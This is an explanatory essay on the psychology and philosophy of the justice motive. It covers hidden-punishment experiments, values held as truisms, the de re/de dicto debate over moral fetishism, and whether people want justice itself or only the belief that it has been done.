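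Hidden punishment cannot teach the offender anything, so people's use of it is good evidence that they want more than to prevent the next offence. It is weaker evidence that they want offenders to get what they deserve. Crockett and colleagues define retribution as wanting the offender to suffer. Someone who wants offenders to get what they deserve also wants the suffering to fit the offence, and should object if the punishment goes too far or if somebody else has already imposed enough. A vengeful person may still want to add punishment of their own. The experiment had only one punisher per game, so it could not separate these two motives.

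People who want impartial justice should also care equally about every victim. But the punishers spent more on hidden retribution when the trustee had cheated them than when the trustee had cheated the bystander. A study by New York University psychologists, published the same month and covered by PsyPost in *Compensation and punishment* (2014), found instead that people were more likely to punish a non-violent offence against someone else than one against themselves. People in that study could also compensate the victim, which may be why victims were less interested in punishment.

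Some psychologists think that even punishing on a stranger's behalf serves the punisher. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that people who don't know how an offender would treat them infer it from how the offender treats others, and punish accordingly. Once they have direct information, they base their punishment on that instead. This counts against principlism, since a person who wants justice should mind a cheat who cheats only other people.

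McCullough (2015) argues in *What Does Revenge Want?* that the goal of revenge is deterrence. Deterrence may explain why revenge evolved without being what the avenger wants. People like sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but someone eating a cake may want only the taste. Similarly, people may have evolved to enjoy punishing because it deterred enemies, and now want offenders to suffer even when nobody can learn from it.

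People's accounts of their own motives are little help here. As reasons for their choices, Crockett's punishers rated deterrence at 3.1 out of 5 and retribution at only 1.8. Those who rated deterrence higher did tend to spend more on open than on hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42). But their ratings of retribution were unrelated to how much they spent on hidden punishment (0.02). They may have been ashamed of wanting revenge or unaware of it.

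### Ideals that people have never had to defend

People say they want equality or justice much more readily than they say they want revenge. Maio and Olson (1998) suggest in *Values as truisms* that such values are like truisms, which almost everybody accepts and hardly anyone questions. In the first of their three experiments, listing reasons for a value changed how important people thought it was, which should not happen if they already had reasons for it. In the second, people's ratings changed only if the experimenters had not given them supporting reasons beforehand.

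Someone can want an ideal for its own sake without having an argument for it. Most people would also struggle to explain why they want to avoid pain, and we would expect an ultimate goal to have no further reason behind it. But if people do want the ideal for its own sake, it is hard to explain why the ratings changed so easily. An overseer who has cared about equal shares for years shouldn't care noticeably more or less after ten minutes of writing.

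Having reasons for a value seems to strengthen it. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that people who had first come up with reasons to support equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it. Reasons also motivate behaviour more than merely bringing the value to mind does, according to Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*.

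Personality questionnaires modestly predict fair behaviour. Some measure *justice sensitivity*, which is how much injustice bothers a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who are more bothered by committing injustice are more likely to split money equally in a dictator game, with a correlation of 0.30. That accounts for about 9% of the variation in how people split the money. People who are especially sensitive to being victims of injustice are less likely to split it equally (−0.18). Some of what people call a concern for justice is therefore a concern about their own share.

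Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler found a clearer difference by comparing two games in which one player split 100 points with another. People who scored lowest on the trait of honesty-humility offered nearly half the points when the other player could refuse, but only a little over 20 when the other player had no say. Those who scored highest offered about the same in both games. Fear of refusal cannot explain their offers, but kindness or a wish to feel honest could.

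### Wanting what is just, and wanting it because it is just

A sincere desire for justice can take two forms. One overseer may want two workers to get equal shares because they have worked equally hard. If equal shares are just, this overseer wants something just, perhaps without ever thinking about justice. Another overseer wants to do whatever is just, and chooses equal shares only after deciding that justice requires them. Philosophers call the first desire *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about the description).

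Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains the difference with the sentence "I want a sloop". It can mean that I want a particular boat, which happens to be a sloop (de re), or that I want some sloop or other (de dicto). I need to know what a sloop is only in the second case. Likewise, a small child with no idea of justice can want what is just de re, but wanting it de dicto requires the concept.

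The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the de dicto desire to do what is right is a "fetish". Smith was arguing against externalism, the view that a moral judgment moves people to act only if they also have a separate desire, such as a desire to be moral. He starts from the fact that good people's motives follow their moral judgments. Suppose a friend persuades a good person who has always voted for the libertarians that it is right to vote for the social democrats. The person will then want to do so. Their old desire to vote libertarian cannot explain this, so Smith thinks externalists must say that the person wanted all along to do whatever is right, and that their other moral desires derive from this one.

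Smith finds it ugly to picture a good person as motivated by a general desire to do what is right. A man who can save either his wife or a stranger should save his wife because he loves her. If he saves her because he has concluded that it is right, he has, in Bernard Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Smith therefore holds that moral judgments themselves motivate people, at least when those people are rational.

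Smith makes this charge against wanting rightness, but does not extend it to justice. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, quotes Smith's list of what good people care about for its own sake, which includes honesty, the welfare of friends, people getting what they deserve, justice and equality. So an overseer who wants justice for itself is a good person by Smith's standards. Still, a short-changed worker might prefer an overseer who cares about her to one who cares about justice and sees her as an instance of it. This worry is more serious between friends than between strangers, since an overseer moved only by affection will tend to favour the workers they like.

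Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied in 1999 that an externalist can accept that a good person has other basic motives besides the desire to be moral. People can want to do what is right and also care directly about their friends, honesty and fairness. Someone may even start with the desire to do what is right and develop the other concerns later, as when a child who is polite to strangers out of duty comes to care about their feelings.

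Other replies give cases in which the de dicto desire to do what is right looks admirable. Lillehammer describes a woman who is tired of her husband and tempted to have an affair. For the moment she does not care about his feelings, and only her standing desire to do what is right stops her. In another case, a father knows that his son is a murderer and will go to the gas chamber if reported. The father tells the police because he thinks it is right. It would be strange to demand that a good father want to report his son for its own sake. Bosco adds the case of Sean, who would gain financially if the libertarians won but votes for the social democrats because he thinks it is right.

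These cases show that the desire is not always a vice, but Smith could accept them and still insist that it should stay in the background. James Dreier suggests that it could do so as a second-order desire to have the right desires, which might cause good people to care about particular things directly. A convert to social democracy would then want fairer wages for their own sake, even though the wish to be moral first led them to care.

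R. Jay Wallace agrees with much of Svavarsdóttir's reply but thinks it fails to address another kind of fetishism, which is attachment to something that does not deserve it. If some people just happen to want to be moral, as some happen to like clams, the account does not explain why morality merits their concern. Wallace (2001) argues that good people see the rightness of an act as a reason to do it. The same is true of justice, since an overseer who wants just shares usually thinks that anyone in their position ought to want them.

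Experiments on fairness rarely distinguish wanting a particular outcome, such as an equal chance for another person, from wanting to do whatever is right. Labels such as "be fair" affect people's choices, which suggests that some people do choose an action because they see it as moral. But Batson's participants who let the experimenter flip the coin could have had either desire and made the same choice.

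### Justice or the belief that justice is done

The psychologist Melvin Lerner has made the longest case for a separate justice motive. Batson explains in *Justice Motivation and Moral Motivation* (2002) that, in Lerner's account, the core of this motive is a need to believe in a just world, in which people get what they deserve. Seeing an innocent person suffer threatens this belief and arouses the motive. Lerner and Clayton argue that many acts psychologists attribute to self-interest come from a wish for justice. Lerner adds in *The Justice Motive* (2003) that common research methods hide this because they miss the motive's emotional force and prompt people to give the self-interested answers they think others expect.

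But people can satisfy a need to believe that the world is just without making it more just. Van den Bos and Bal, in *Social-Cognitive and Motivational Processes Underlying the Justice Motive*, describe how people who learn of a terrible crime often try to compensate the victim or punish the criminal, but may start to blame the victim instead if the criminal is unlikely to be caught. Gaucher and colleagues found that people also preserve this belief more subtly, by interpreting and remembering events as if good and bad luck balanced out. Expecting things to even out later may also make the present seem fairer.

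Learning could encourage people to blame victims instead of helping them. Suppose an overseer hears about a worker who lost her savings to a fraud, and feels distress worth −6. Compensating her ends the distress but brings a loss of 4, for a net gain of 2. Deciding that she was careless also ends the distress, without the loss, for a gain of 6. An overseer who learns the value of each response from such results will gradually come to prefer blaming victims, because believing that justice has been done brings relief whether or not the belief is true.

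What a person wants can differ from what sets off the brain's reward signal. On the reward theory of desire, a desire for justice depends on how the reward system responds to representations of justice, and the brain has no other access to whether a worker got her due. If this meant that people want only the thought of justice, it would also mean that nobody wants anything outside their own head. But the brain also learns about a child's safety only through representations, and most parents would rather have a safe child they believe is in danger than a child in danger they believe is safe.

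The content of the thought also doesn't show whether someone wants justice itself. "Justice has been done" is a thought about the workers, but an overseer may welcome it mainly because it lets them sleep. An overseer who values just wages and one who values believing that wages are just would feel the same satisfaction on seeing a fair payslip, but they would rank future situations differently. Suppose an overseer can pay 2 to correct a worker's wages, or pay nothing and take the pill that makes every division look fair. If they give just wages a value of 6, correcting them is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and the pill is worth 0. If they instead give that value to their own future belief that wages are just, correcting the wages is still worth 4, but the pill is worth 6.

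The order in which people respond to crimes is some evidence that they want more than the belief that justice has been done. Blaming the victim usually takes less effort than helping her or pursuing the criminal, so people who wanted only reassurance should blame her first. If they blame her when they cannot punish the criminal, as van den Bos and Bal suggest, blame looks more like a substitute for justice. Crockett's hidden punishments do not help answer this question, because the punishers always knew that the trustee had lost money. Some people leave money in their wills to defend prisoners they will never meet, which is better evidence, though they too may enjoy the thought while they are alive.

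A person who blames victims may still want justice and be wrong about whether it has been done, just as someone who accepts a forged banknote still wants real money. Their reaction to learning the truth is better evidence of what they want. For example, an overseer might learn from a clerk that a worker they thought careless had been cheated. An overseer who then pays her back probably wanted her to have what she was owed, while one who is annoyed with the clerk may have wanted only to believe that she already had it.
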